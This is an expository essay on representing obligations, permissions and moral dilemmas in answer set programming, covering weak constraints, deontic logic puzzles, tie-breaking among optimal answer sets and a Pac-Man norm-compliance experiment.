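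However, finding just one optimal answer set is often easier with a partial order. Brewka and colleagues tested asprin on 193 problems from eight classes, with a limit of 900 seconds for each. It took 190 seconds on average to minimize a count or a sum of weights, and ran out of time on 11 problems. With `subset`, it took 93 seconds on average and ran out of time on five. Any answer set with the lowest sum of positive weights is also optimal under `subset`, but so are many others, and the search can stop at any of them. For the same reason, combining 16 smaller preferences with `pareto` took 229 seconds on average, compared with 470 for ranking them one above another.

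## Whether optimal answer sets separate the obligatory from the permitted

Whichever ranking a program uses, the solver returns the optimal answer sets, and these are courses of action, not verdicts. The obvious way to get verdicts from them is to apply cautious and brave consequence to the optimal answer sets alone:

- An action is obligatory if every optimal answer set contains it.
- It is permitted if at least one optimal answer set contains it.
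- It is forbidden if no optimal answer set contains it.

In *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, Kowalski and Satoh define obligation for logic programs with abduction, which Saptawijaya and Pereira also used for the trolley problem. Kowalski and Satoh turn every duty that people can break into a goal with a worse alternative, such as "return the book or become liable to a fine", and rank the ways of satisfying all the goals. Something is obligatory if it is true in all the best ways of satisfying them. It is forbidden if its negation is obligatory, and otherwise it is permitted.

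### The match with deontic logic

The usual semantics of standard deontic logic takes the set of acceptable worlds as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant that derives this set from a ranking of worlds. Every world is at least as good as itself, the ranking is transitive, and any two worlds are comparable. The Limit Assumption adds that there is always a best world. Something is then obligatory if it holds in all the best worlds.

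Weak constraints meet these conditions. They rank answer sets by penalty, and this ranking is transitive and can compare any two answer sets. Every program with an answer set also has an optimal one.

Obligation and permission are also duals, meaning that each can be defined from the other using negation. Going to dinner is permitted exactly when staying away is not obligatory, because some optimal answer set contains the dinner exactly when not all of them omit it. The duality holds even for a program without answer sets, but the principle that whatever is obligatory is also permitted fails for such a program, as it did when both of the parent's duties were hard constraints. Weak constraints never eliminate every answer set, so the principle holds exactly when the rules and hard constraints leave at least one.

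The next table applies the definitions to two versions of the parent's program. In the ranked version, the duty to the child is at level 2 and the duty to the friend is at level 1. In the tied version, both duties are at level 1, with equal weights and separate labels.

| | Ranked | Tied |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal answer sets | {do(help)} | {do(help)} and {do(meet)} |
| Taking the child to hospital | obligatory | permitted, not obligatory |
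| Going to dinner | forbidden | permitted, not obligatory |
| Doing one or the other | obligatory | obligatory |
| Doing neither | forbidden | forbidden |

These results are sensible, at least if the two duties in the tied version really are equal. "Forbidden" here means wrong after weighing everything, so it can apply to keeping a promise.

Partial orders fit less neatly. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, proved that reflexive, transitive and connected rankings yield standard deontic logic, while rankings without these restrictions yield a weaker logic that allows obligations to conflict. The conflicts arise from defining something as obligatory if it holds in some world and in every world at least as good as that one, rather than in every optimal answer set. The two definitions always agree with weak constraints. They differ on the evening when the parent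 had to choose between a farewell dinner and helping with exam revision, which asprin's `subset` comparison left incomparable. No other answer set is at least as good as the one with the dinner, so the first definition makes the dinner obligatory, and it makes the revision obligatory for the same reason. Under the second definition, neither is obligatory, and the parent's situation cannot be distinguished from a tie.

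### Facts that turn into duties

The definitions give wrong results for statements that are not actions. If the parent's program contains the fact `ill.`, then every optimal answer set contains `ill`, so by these definitions it is obligatory that the child be ill.

In the Good Samaritan puzzle, Kowalski and Satoh write Jones's duty as the goal "if Smith has been robbed, Jones helps him", and prefer outcomes in which nobody robs Smith. Before any robbery, there are two best outcomes. Smith is not robbed in either, and Jones helps him in only one, so it is obligatory that Smith not be robbed but not that Jones help. Once Smith has been robbed, the only remaining outcome is that Jones helps him. Helping is now obligatory, as it should be, but so is the robbery. Kowalski and Satoh admit that this is unintuitive, but reply that nobody has to cause the robbery to satisfy the goal, because it has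 already happened. They conclude that deontic logic should focus less on what follows from duties and more on how an agent satisfies them.

A programmer can act on this reply by considering only action atoms, as with the donor's gifts. This excludes the child's illness, as well as side effects such as the death of the person on the side track in the trolley problem. That death occurs in the only remaining answer set, but nobody has a duty to cause it.

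However, some facts are about actions. In Chisholm's puzzle, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours but doesn't. Kowalski and Satoh represent this by removing going from his options, which makes it obligatory for him *not* to go. A stricter filter would accept a verdict only if the agent could have done otherwise, that is, only if the program without its weak constraints has an answer set in which the agent acts differently. This filter would reject Jones's supposed duty to stay away.

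The stricter filter works only if the hard constraints describe what is possible. If the duty to the child is a hard constraint, as in the encoding by Gupta and colleagues, every answer set contains the trip to the hospital before any ranking, so the filter discards a real duty. The filter also cannot restore the duty that Jones broke, which the program needs a separate atom to represent.

### Facts that nobody knows

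When a program leaves a fact open, the solver can choose it along with the action. Oshima, in *On Supererogation*, discusses a well-known example. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. Floodwater is coming, and there are enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking one sends all the water into the other. If both stay open, each fills halfway and only the lowest miner drowns. Suppose that one choice rule picks the miners' location, another picks the action, and each death costs 1:

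| Action | Deaths if the miners are in A | Deaths if they are in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 0 | 10 |
| Block B | 10 | 0 |
| Block neither | 1 | 1 |

In each of the two optimal answer sets, the rescuers block the shaft the miners are in and nobody dies. Under the program, blocking either shaft is therefore permitted and leaving both open is forbidden. Many people, however, judge that the rescuers should leave both open, since blocking a shaft at random has an even chance of killing all ten miners.

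The program's output does fit another reading of "should", on which the rescuers should block the right shaft, whichever it is, but they cannot act on that advice. According to Oshima, people who say that both shafts should stay open rank the actions by the expected number of lives saved. To follow them, a programmer would delete the choice of location and give each action its expected number of deaths, assuming that the two locations are equally likely. The expected number is 5 for blocking A, 5 for blocking B and 1 for blocking neither. The only optimal answer set then leaves both shafts open, which makes leaving them open obligatory.

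### Comfort and generosity as duties

Suppose the parent can get to the hospital by car or by tram. Both take equally long, but driving is more comfortable. A programmer might add this preference to the ranked program at level 0, below both duties:

```
1 {go(car); go(tram)} 1 :- do(help).
:~ go(tram). [1@0]
```

The parent now drives in the only optimal answer set. Taking the tram is forbidden, although nobody would think it wrong. A preference at the lowest level can't override any duty, but it can still eliminate one of two otherwise equally good options, which makes that option morally prohibited under the definitions.

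The same thing happens to generosity, as in an example Oshima adapts from the linguist Daniel Lassiter. Adam should visit his friend Bob, who has been ill. Visiting Bob and cooking him dinner would be morally better than just visiting, but cooking is optional. As a program:

```
{do(visit)}.
{do(cook)} :- do(visit).
:~ not do(visit). [1@2]
:~ not do(cook). [1@1]
```

| What Adam does | Level 2 | Level 1 |
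|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 |
| visits | 0 | 1 |
| visits and cooks | 0 | 0 |

Only the bottom row is optimal, so cooking is obligatory. Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond duty. No act can be supererogatory if duty requires the best available outcome, because rewarding an act that would otherwise go beyond duty makes it obligatory. If the programmer deletes the last line to avoid this, cooking becomes optional, but the program no longer represents it as any better than not cooking.

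Oshima doubts one possible defense of the original result, which is that Adam morally ought to cook after all. On this defense, people who call cooking optional have switched, without noticing, from judging what Adam morally ought to do to judging what suits him. If people switched standards so easily, they should be at least as inclined to deny that cooking is morally better, yet they accept that it is and still call it optional.

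### A cut-off between duties and advice

A better repair is for the programmer to pick a cut-off level *m*, put duties at *m* or above, and treat everything below as advice. An answer set is morally optimal if no other answer set beats it when only levels *m* and above are compared. The definitions of obligatory, permitted and forbidden then apply to the morally optimal answer sets. Whatever is common to all the answer sets that are optimal when every level is compared is advisable.

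With the cut-off at level 2, Adam has two morally optimal answer sets, one in which he only visits and one in which he also cooks. Visiting is obligatory, and cooking is permitted and advisable. In the parent's program, the cut-off belongs at level 1, because the promise to the friend is a duty. The parent may take the tram, though driving is advisable. Nothing advisable is ever forbidden, because every fully optimal answer set is also morally optimal.

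To compute this, a user runs the solver with only the moral levels and notes the lowest penalties. The answer sets with those penalties are the permissible options. A second run minimizes the penalties at the lower levels among these answer sets.

A program can have more than one cut-off. Oshima thinks "must" and "should" differ in how good the outcome has to be. Oshima's example is a student who *must* turn in at least one paper to pass and *should* turn in two to get a decent grade. If passing is at level 2 and the decent grade at level 1, a cut-off at level 2 gives what the student must do, and one at level 1 gives what the student should do.

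Kindness and comfort are both below the cut-off, so the output does not distinguish Adam's cooking from the parent's driving, although only Adam deserves praise. Distinguishing generous acts requires a separate level or atom.

Sometimes a single concern belongs both above and below the line. In another of Oshima's examples, a doctor tells a patient to have no more than one cup of coffee in the morning, and adds that none would be best but one does little harm. The programmer has to write two weak constraints, one above the line that penalizes each cup after the first and one below it that penalizes every cup. This resembles Oshima's theory, in which one should do something if it is the only way, among the relevant alternatives, to make the situation "good enough". What counts as good enough depends on the context, so someone still has to set the threshold.

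Heroic acts are harder to place. Imagine a woman on her way to a promised lunch who passes a burning house with a stranger inside. Going in would be heroic, and nobody could demand it of her, but she would surely be allowed to miss lunch for it. Suppose that she has time for only one of the two:

| Position of the rescue | Result |
|---|---|
| Below the cut-off, with lunch above it | She may not miss lunch to save the stranger. |
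| Above lunch | She has to enter the burning house. |
| Level with lunch | She may do either, but without a lunch date she would have to enter. |

None of these is right. The programmer can get the intended result by writing the rescue into the duty as an exception, and by recommending it below the line:

```
:~ not do(lunch), not do(rescue). [1@2]
:~ not do(rescue). [1@1]
```

With the cut-off at level 2, she may go to lunch or enter the house, and entering is advisable. If she had not promised anyone lunch, the first of these constraints would be absent and the rescue would remain optional. But the programmer has to write the exception by hand for every small duty that a heroic act may override, which the ranking was meant to avoid.

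### Permission when every option breaks a duty

In the tied version of the parent's program, both actions are permitted, though each breaks a duty. This is harmless if the duties are minor. But a program for Sophie also permits both choices, and anyone who believes in genuine dilemmas would say that she does wrong either way. That verdict is impossible under the definitions, because they always permit the best available option, however bad it is.

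In Kowalski and Satoh's version of Sartre's student, the student's goals are to join the Resistance or incur one sanction, and to stay with his mother or incur another. He cannot do both, so in each of the two best outcomes he fulfils one duty and incurs the sanction for the other. The only obligation regarding his actions is to join or stay, which does not show that either choice leaves a duty unfulfilled. Kowalski and Satoh observe that every outcome is "less than ideal", and the sanction atoms record why, much as `unfulfilled` atoms do. The sanction atoms must not count as actions, because each of the best outcomes includes a sanction and the student would then have a duty to incur one or the other.

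A test for permissibility needs the `overridden` and `wrong` atoms as well as the moral cost, because a cost shows that a duty is unfulfilled but not whether another duty overrides it. Suppose an action were permitted only if it belonged to an optimal answer set with no moral cost. Neither of Sophie's choices would then be permitted, which is the result the defender of dilemmas wants. But the parent would not be permitted to go to the hospital either, because going breaks a promise and has a moral cost of 1.

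### Obligations written inside the answer sets

The common core by Hatschka and colleagues puts the atoms `O` and `F` into the answer sets, but Hatschka warns against reading the verdicts directly from them. If someone has to rest or walk, there are two answer sets, one in which the person walks and walking is obligatory, and another in which the person rests and resting is obligatory. Each contains an obligation that nobody has imposed, since the person only has to do one or the other. Hatschka explains that neither obligation is really derived and that the agent may choose between the answer sets.

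Hatschka's two answer sets assume that resting and walking exclude each other. If the person can do both at different times, the common core yields four optimal answer sets:

| Marked as obligatory | What the person does |
|---|---|
| walking | walks |
| walking | walks and rests |
| resting | rests |
| resting | walks and rests |

In two of the four answer sets, the person does the same things, but a different action is marked as obligatory. This difference has no moral meaning. Neither obligation is a cautious consequence, so the duty to do one or the other does not appear unless the programmer gives it its own atom.

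The encoding of Ross's paradox, in which one ought to mail a letter, also has two optimal answer sets. Hatschka and colleagues point out that these sets differ only in whether the agent also burns the letter. Both contain the obligation to mail it, and neither contains an obligation or a prohibition about burning it. Here the actions and the verdict atoms both indicate that mailing is obligatory and burning is optional.

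The agreement ends when Hatschka adds a hard constraint that nobody can both mail and burn the letter. One optimal answer set remains, and in it the agent does not burn the letter. The agent's actions suggest that burning is forbidden, but the same answer set contains `-F(burn)`, which means that burning is *not* forbidden. Including the prohibition would add a penalty, and it isn't needed because the duty to mail the letter already prevents the burning. For the same reason, the optimal answer set for the parent contains no ban on going to dinner. Someone who took the absence of a ban as permission would conclude that the parent may leave the sick child at home.

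In this encoding it is therefore safer to read permissions from the actions. The cut-off also has to be at level 1, where unnecessary verdicts are penalized. If it were at level 2, those penalties would count only as advice, and some of the morally optimal answer sets for the mailing program would again contain an obligation to burn the letter, provided it is possible to both mail and burn it.

Kowalski and Satoh accept the conclusion that one ought to mail or burn the letter. They consider it harmless because the agent does not burn the letter in any of the best outcomes, so burning it does not fulfil the duty. On this view, the paradox comes from confusing what a duty implies with what satisfies it.

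### Weak and strong permission

An action has weak permission if nothing forbids it and strong permission if somebody has expressly allowed it. Cabalar (2022), in *Deontic ASP*, illustrates the difference with two rules for parking:

```
park :- not -can_park.
park :- can_park.
```

The upper rule lets a driver park wherever there is no evidence of a prohibition, while the lower rule requires evidence of permission.

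Permission through optimal answer sets is weak. If a hospital has no rule about parking in its yard, parking there is permitted because it adds no penalty to an answer set. A sign expressly allowing parents of patients to park there changes neither the penalty nor the optimal answer sets. Kowalski and Satoh explain that a weak permission lapses when an opposing obligation arrives, whereas a strong permission, such as the one on the sign, conflicts with it. If the hospital then bans parking, a parent may no longer park in the yard if there is no sign, but if there is one, somebody has to decide whether the sign or the ban prevails.

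Kowalski and Satoh represent a strong permission as a duty not to punish. Their example is a park that bans vehicles but admits authorized ones. One goal makes anyone who drives into the park liable to a fine, and another rules out liability for authorized drivers. The two goals contradict each other when an authorized driver enters the park. For the permission to prevail, the programmer has to restrict the ban to non-exempt vehicles and specify that authorized vehicles are exempt.

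A permission and a duty have different effects on the best outcomes when they serve as exceptions to a rule. Take the rule against eating with one's fingers. If asparagus *must* be eaten by hand, there are two best outcomes: the diner has no asparagus and doesn't eat with their fingers, or has asparagus and eats it with their fingers. If asparagus *may* be eaten by hand, there is a third, in which the diner eats it with cutlery. Optimization represents the effect of this permission because the permission lifts a ban, but it doesn't represent permissions that lift no ban, such as the one on the sign in the hospital yard.

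### Deontic equilibrium logic

*Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation* (Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, 2023) builds these distinctions into the language. Equilibrium logic describes what answer set programs mean. The paper extends it with two atoms for every statement *p*, one for "*p* is obligatory" and one for "*p* is forbidden". In an ordinary program, these become `ob(p)` and `fb(p)`, and `h(p)` records that *p* actually holds. Unlike the `O` of the common core, `ob(p)` does not force the agent to comply, so a duty remains in the answer set even if the agent breaks it.

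The two kinds of negation then give two kinds of permission. `not fb(p)` is implicit permission, because the program has not derived a ban, and `-fb(p)` is explicit permission. Cabalar and colleagues imagine a newcomer who wants to build a fence if it is permitted. A careful newcomer waits for `-fb(fence)`, while an adventurous one builds as long as the program contains `not fb(fence)` and abandons the plan on learning of a ban.

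A programmer can also decide what silence means for a whole list of actions:

```
-fb(X) :- act(X), not fb(X).
fb(X) :- act(X), not -fb(X).
```

The upper rule permits everything that is not forbidden, which suits a public square. The lower rule forbids everything that is not expressly permitted, which suits a military base. A program should contain only one of them, because together they block each other, and every action that no other rule mentions is permitted in some answer sets and forbidden in others.

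The lower rule also handles exceptions well. In the fence puzzle, the permission for cottages by the sea removes the ban on fences. This also removes the duty to paint the fence white, because that duty applies only to forbidden fences. With weak constraints, the programmer had to attach the seaside exception to both norms.

Standard deontic logic never allows the same thing to be both obligatory and forbidden. Cabalar and colleagues weaken this rule, so that it applies only while it is open what happens:

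```
:- ob(P), fb(P), not h(P), not -h(P).
```

Suppose that the regulations ban fences but require one by the sea. A program for a seaside cottage then has no answer set, which Cabalar and colleagues regard as the right result for a dilemma. If the owner builds a fence, the program has an answer set in which the ban is broken, and if the owner decides against building one, it has an answer set in which the requirement is broken.

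This test for dilemmas depends on how the programmer writes the program. It does not detect a dilemma in the parent's evening, which has two duties, `ob(meet)` and `ob(help)`, but no prohibition. It detects the clash only if the programmer adds a rule that a duty to do one thing is a prohibition on the other. A rule that makes the owner either build the fence or definitely not build it would also hide the seaside dilemma, because every answer set would then settle whether the fence is built. There would be two answer sets, each with a violation, and a weak constraint on violations could rank them.

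Disjunctive duties are also a problem in this logic. "It is obligatory to rest or walk" means the same as "it is obligatory to rest or it is obligatory to walk", so the program again has two answer sets with a different duty in each. Cabalar and colleagues acknowledge that they lose this expressive power by reducing every formula to simple atoms.

Cabalar and Moar, in *deolingo*, turned the logic into a tool that runs on clingo. It has separate expressions for things that optimization treats alike:

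| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `permitted` | express permission |
| `permitted_implicitly` | no derived ban |
| `permitted_by_default` | grants permission unless there is a ban |
| `optional` | express permission both to do it and to leave it |
| `violated_obligation` | a duty that someone has definitely not fulfilled |
| `non_fulfilled_obligation` | a duty without evidence that anyone has fulfilled it |

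The last two differ when the authorities cannot find a person's tax payment, as opposed to when the person has demonstrably not paid. When a dilemma leaves a program without an answer set, Cabalar and Moar use the `--weak` option to turn the rule against dilemmas into a weak constraint. The tool then names the action that is both obligatory and forbidden, which is more useful than the message UNSATISFIABLE alone. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) extends the logic to norms that involve time.

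### Using atoms and optimization together

A program can use both methods. Here is the parent's evening with a sign that allows parking in the hospital yard:

```
promised.
ill.
{do(meet); do(help)}.
:- do(meet), do(help).
{do(park)} :- do(help).
ob(meet) :- promised.
ob(help) :- ill.
-fb(park).
:~ ob(help), not do(help). [1@2]
:~ ob(meet), not do(meet). [1@1]
```

There are two optimal answer sets. The parent takes the child to hospital in both and parks in the yard in one.

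| What is true of the evening | How it appears |
|---|---|
| The parent has a duty to meet the friend. | `ob(meet)` is in the answer sets. |
| The parent should go to the hospital all the same. | `do(help)` is in every optimal answer set. |
| The parent may park in the yard or elsewhere. | `do(park)` is in one optimal answer set and not in the other. |
| Somebody has expressly allowed parking there. | `-fb(park)` is in the answer sets. |

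The atoms record each party's normative position before the optimization weighs the competing duties. Without optimization, the programmer would have to specify the right action for every combination of duties that might apply. But the optimization values do not show which duty was outweighed or who granted a permission, so the program has to record these separately.

Neither method records a norm that does not currently apply. On an evening when the child is well, the program derives no `ob(help)`, and nothing in its answer sets shows that the parent would have to help if the child fell ill. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) separates the two by treating a conditional obligation as an explicit statement of its own, from which an unconditional obligation follows once the condition holds. An answer set program can imitate this with a fact for each norm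 and one general rule:

```
norm(help,ill).
norm(meet,promised).
ob(X) :- norm(X,C), holds(C).
```

If the facts about the evening are written as `holds(ill).` and `holds(promised).`, these lines replace the two separate rules for `ob`. Every answer set then contains the atom `norm(help,ill)`, whether or not the child is ill, while `ob(help)` appears only when the norm applies.

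## Choosing one answer set to act on

A program may list both of Sophie's choices as optimal, but she can act on only one of them. A program that controls a machine also has to choose one course of action when several are tied. If nobody has decided how to break the tie, the result depends on how the solver searches.

### One solution by default

For a program with weak constraints, clingo computes one optimal answer set by default. The argument 0, which normally lists every answer set, here only makes the solver continue until it has shown that its latest answer set is optimal. Potassco's older manual, *guide 2.0*, describes four settings of the option `--opt-mode`. The table applies them to the version of the parent's program in which the duties to the friend and the child have equal weight.

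| Setting | Answer sets returned | In the parent's case |
|---|---|---|
| `opt` (default) | one optimal answer set | hospital or dinner |
| `optN` | all optimal answer sets | hospital and dinner |
| `enum` with a bound of 2 | all with a cost of 2 or less | hospital, dinner and staying at home |
| `ignore` | all, whatever they cost | hospital, dinner and staying at home |

The command `clingo --opt-mode=optN 0 evening.lp` prints every optimal answer set. Adding `--quiet=1` hides the worse answer sets the solver finds along the way.

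Under the default setting, clingo prints the last answer set it found, its cost and a message that this is the optimum. The message is the same whether or not another answer set is equally good, so a program can settle a dilemma without anyone noticing it. Which option clingo returns depends on settings that have nothing to do with ethics. According to the manual, more than 80 parameters affect the solver's performance, and they allow an estimated 10⁵⁹ or so configurations. People choose among these for speed, but changing a setting to make Sophie's program run faster may also change which child it saves. If several threads compete to find a solution, the result can even differ between two runs of the same program.

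Some recent work with language models follows the same convention. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025), a benchmark, asks a model to produce one answer set and tells it that there may be others. One of its sample programs consists of two rules that block each other, and either solution counts as a full answer, which is reasonable for a test of logic. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) describes models that write answer set programs and correct them without human help. Neither paper deals with norms, but if a model wrote moral rules this way and a machine acted on the first answer set, people might never learn that there had been a choice.

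### Fixed rules and lotteries

The simplest remedy is a fixed rule, such as taking the first option in alphabetical order. Anyone can predict the result and check it afterwards. This is harmless when one donor is choosing between two honest charities, but if a thousand donors use the same program, the food charity gets a thousand gifts and the water charity gets none, although the program rates them as equally good. Alphabetical order isn't always neutral, either. It would save Sophie's daughter every time, because "daughter" comes before "son" in English. A rule can instead use further moral principles, as in the case of the fugitive, but this doesn't help when the options have identical records.

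A lottery avoids favouring the same side every time, provided that it draws among actions and not among answer sets. Suppose the parent could take the child to hospital by car or by tram, with no preference between them in the program. The tied version then has three optimal answer sets, two for the hospital and one for dinner. A fair draw among them gives the hospital a two-thirds chance because there are two ways of getting there. Projecting the answer sets onto the two main actions before the draw makes the chances equal. Randomising the solver's search does not guarantee equal chances, since some answer sets may be easier to reach than others.

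An agent that keeps revising its plans also has to remember the result of the draw. Otherwise the parent could set off for the hospital, draw again on the way and turn round for dinner. The economist Mark Machina described a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. Before the toss she prefers tossing to choosing a child herself, but once the coin has landed she has no reason to toss it again. A program can imitate her by storing the result of the draw as a fact.

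### Should Sophie draw lots?

The main argument for a lottery is fairness. In a 1990 essay, the philosopher John Broome distinguished claims, which are duties owed to a particular person, from other reasons for giving that person something. He argued that fairness requires satisfying equal claims equally, and that when only one person can have the good, an equal chance of getting it is the nearest substitute. Sophie's children have equal claims on her, so on this view she has a reason to draw lots. The charities have no claim on the donor, who can just pick one. Similarly, in the 1842 trial of a sailor who had helped throw passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat, an American judge told the jury that people in equal positions should have drawn lots.

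A critic can answer that a chance of rescue is worth nothing to the child who loses. Another economist, Peter Diamond, raised the underlying issue in 1967 as an objection to utilitarianism. If two outcomes are equally good, a theory that ranks only outcomes cannot rank a coin toss between them above choosing one outright, yet the toss seems fairer. Either fairness matters in addition to the outcome, or this intuition is mistaken. Weak constraints have the same limitation, because each answer set describes one outcome and its penalty doesn't depend on how somebody picked it. A programmer who thinks the procedure matters has to add drawing lots to the program as a separate action.

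Sartre's student is a different case because his options may be incomparable instead of equal, and the choice is partly about what kind of person he will be. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose for himself. Ruth Chang has argued in later work that when two options are on a par, people can give themselves a reason for one by committing to it. Tossing a coin involves no such commitment. There may also be a right answer that the student doesn't know, in which case he would do better to find out more about the army, if he has time.

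A lottery therefore seems suitable for Sophie but not for the student. But the lottery doesn't settle whether Sophie does wrong, so the program should still record her unfulfilled duty to the child who loses the draw.

### Leaving the choice to a person

A person may know things that are missing from the program, and can be held responsible for the decision. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) uses answer set programming to plan under norms. In its example, a software agent offers plans to the people in charge after an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 points and organizing a survivors' camp is worth 18. Building a shelter too soon after detecting a shock carries a penalty of 5, and failing to stop the water supply soon after detecting poison carries a penalty of 10. A plan's utility is the value of its goals minus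 its penalties.

| Goals achieved | Norms violated | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| hospital | none | 25 |
| hospital and camp | shelter built too soon after two detected shocks | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| hospital and camp | none | 43 |

The last plan is the only optimal one here. If several plans tied for the highest utility, Shams and colleagues would let the agent choose any of them. But their diagrams give the people in charge a reason to consider more than total utility. Detecting a shock is one of the agent's own actions, and the plan worth 43 is the plan worth 33 without the two later detections. Both plans build the shelter at the same time, but the plan worth 43 avoids the penalties because the agent skips those checks.

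Plans with equal totals can also differ morally. Suppose that the best plan is unavailable and the penalty for building too soon is 9 instead of 5. The plan that meets both goals is then worth 43 − 18 = 25, the same as the plan with only the hospital. The program ranks them equally, but the people in charge may not consider them interchangeable, because the first ignores a safety rule twice and the second leaves the survivors without a camp.

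Some ties result from a mistake in the program. The printed program adds up the goals' values without labelling them, so it counts equal values only once, as clingo did with the parent's unlabelled duties. If the camp were also worth 25, a plan that achieved both goals would score no more than one that achieved only the hospital.

A crude scale can produce false ties too. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, discuss a self-driving car in an emergency. An earlier system ranked the car's plans only by their number of steps, which made these three routes equivalent:

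| Route | Penalty on a scale of 1 to 3 for each violation |
|---|---|
| Drive on while pedestrians are crossing | 3, or 6 if the car also runs a red light |
| Enter a no-entry street, then drive at 65 mph where the limit is 45 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Enter the same street, but keep to the speed limit | 3 |

Tummala and Inclezan introduce the penalties to separate such plans, which eliminates the speeding route. But on the scale shown here, endangering pedestrians still ties with entering a no-entry street if the traffic light is green, so a car that breaks ties at random might choose the plan that endangers pedestrians half the time. They offer the scale only as an illustration and later refine the penalty for the pedestrian rule.

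Tummala and Inclezan also treat conflicting rules differently from competing plans. If one rule permits an action, another forbids it and neither has priority, the rules have two answer sets. They take this to mean that the rules are probably badly designed, and they assume rules with exactly one answer set. Ambiguous traffic rules should be revised before any car relies on them. But if Sophie's dilemma is genuine, revising the rules cannot remove the conflict between her two duties.

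A person can compare only a few plans at once. *Computing Diverse Optimal Stable Models* (Romero, Schaub and Wanko, 2016) provides ways to select optimal answer sets that differ from one another. The people in charge could then see a few plans that differ in important ways, instead of many versions of the same plan.

### Pac-Man under vegan rules

A machine that acts many times a minute cannot ask a person at every step. It can instead use a policy, a way of choosing actions that it has learned through trial and error. The norms determine which actions are acceptable, and the policy then picks one of them. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) pursues a similar aim without answer set programming. The method searches for the policy that best accomplishes the agent's mission among those that satisfy the norms.

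Hatschka and colleagues used the video game Pac-Man to test their method of encoding norms as weak constraints. Pac-Man has to eat all the pellets in a maze while avoiding a blue ghost and an orange ghost, which can kill him. After he eats a larger pellet, the ghosts become scared for a while, and he can eat them for 200 extra points each. The vegan norms forbid eating either ghost, while the vegetarian norms forbid eating the blue ghost but allow eating the orange one.

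The comparison is with Neufeld and colleagues' 2021 supervisor, which used defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties whose rules can have exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes how this supervisor checks for compliance during play. Hatschka and colleagues replaced the supervisor with their program and kept the rest of the software. The agent trained on 250 games and then played 1,000 test games, always from the same starting position. The table also includes their results for a third set of norms, weak vegan.

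| | Vegan, earlier supervisor | Vegan, weak constraints | Vegetarian, earlier supervisor | Vegetarian, weak constraints | Weak vegan, weak constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 90.7% | 91.2% | 94.0% | 90.6% | 89.9% |
| Average score | 1,210 | 1,217 | 1,414 | 1,366 | 1,204 |
| Highest score | 1,708 | 1,538 | 1,742 | 1,751 | 1,731 |
| Blue ghosts eaten per 1,000 games | 23 | 13 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
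| Orange ghosts eaten per 1,000 games | 20 | 18 | 790 | 788 | 43 |
| Average running time | 10.1 s | 6.7 s | 9.8 s | 6.5 s | 6.7 s |

The clearest improvement is in speed, since the earlier supervisor took about 50% longer under both sets of norms. Both supervisors enforced the norms well. In another team's experiment, an agent that gave the vegan norm little importance ate around two ghosts per game, compared with 31 in 1,000 games here. The other differences under the vegan norms, five extra wins and ten fewer blue ghosts in 1,000 games, could easily be luck because the ghosts move partly at random.

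Under the vegetarian norms, the new program ate nine fewer blue ghosts but lost 34 more games, a difference that is harder to explain as luck. Hatschka suggests that Pac-Man runs into the dangerous orange ghost, and loses, to avoid eating the scared blue one. The norms forbid eating the blue ghost but include no rule about staying alive, so survival affects only how the learned policy chooses among the moves the norms leave open. Hatschka counts the result as a success because the program did what the norms required. Whether it is an improvement depends on whether Pac-Man ought to die to spare a blue ghost, and the programmer decided that by leaving survival out of the norms.

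The weak vegan norms are more complicated. Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, and he must not eat the orange one unless he has already eaten a ghost. After eating any ghost, he must stop for one move. Protecting the blue ghost takes priority over the other two duties. The program needs a record that Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, so the supervisor adds this fact to every later run. Pac-Man ate fewer blue ghosts and more orange ones than under the vegan norms, as the ranking would suggest. The running time hardly changed. There are no results for the earlier supervisor under these norms.

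Most of the difficulty was in describing the game. Hatschka needed 32 weak constraints to express that Pac-Man should not eat the blue ghost, because the program has to account for the ghost's position and the moves that could lead to a collision. The program evaluates only one move ahead, so if Pac-Man and a ghost approach a large pellet from different directions, he may eat the pellet and then immediately eat the newly scared ghost.

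The experiment shows that a solver can enforce norms quickly in a small world with simple rules. It doesn't test whether several answer sets represent permissible options or a conflict of duties. When scared ghosts trap Pac-Man from both sides, the program ranks standing still as less bad than moving towards either ghost, so the ranking resolves the conflict before the policy chooses a move. When several moves remain, the policy picks the one with the highest expected score. The wins, scores and number of ghosts eaten would be the same whether those moves were interpreted as permissible options or as a conflict of duties.

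Choosing by score is sensible when none of the remaining moves breaks a duty. But if every option broke a duty and the options were morally tied, a policy trained on points would choose the violation that scored higher, even though the score is morally irrelevant to that choice.

### Explaining the choice

The friend waiting at the restaurant deserves a fuller explanation than "going to the hospital was optimal." The explanation should include the duty the parent left unfulfilled, the options the parent rejected, and the reasons. If there was a tie, it should also include how the tie was broken.

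| | Donor | Parent | Sophie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | food charity | hospital | son |
| Equally good options | water charity | none | daughter |
| Rejected options | sham charity | dinner, staying at home | refusing to choose |
| Unfulfilled duty | none | meeting the friend, overridden by the duty to the child | saving her daughter, not overridden |
| What settled the choice | alphabetical order | ranking of duties | lottery |

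Listing all the optimal answer sets shows which options tie for best. Pajunen and Janhunen (2021), in *Solution Enumeration by Optimality in Answer Set Programming*, also list the next-best answer sets. For the ranked version of the parent's program, the list would start with the hospital, continue with dinner and end with staying at home. To answer the friend's question about dinner, one can also add the constraint `:- not do(meet).` and run the program again. Because the child gets no help, the best remaining answer set has a penalty of 1 at level 2, compared with 0 for the hospital.

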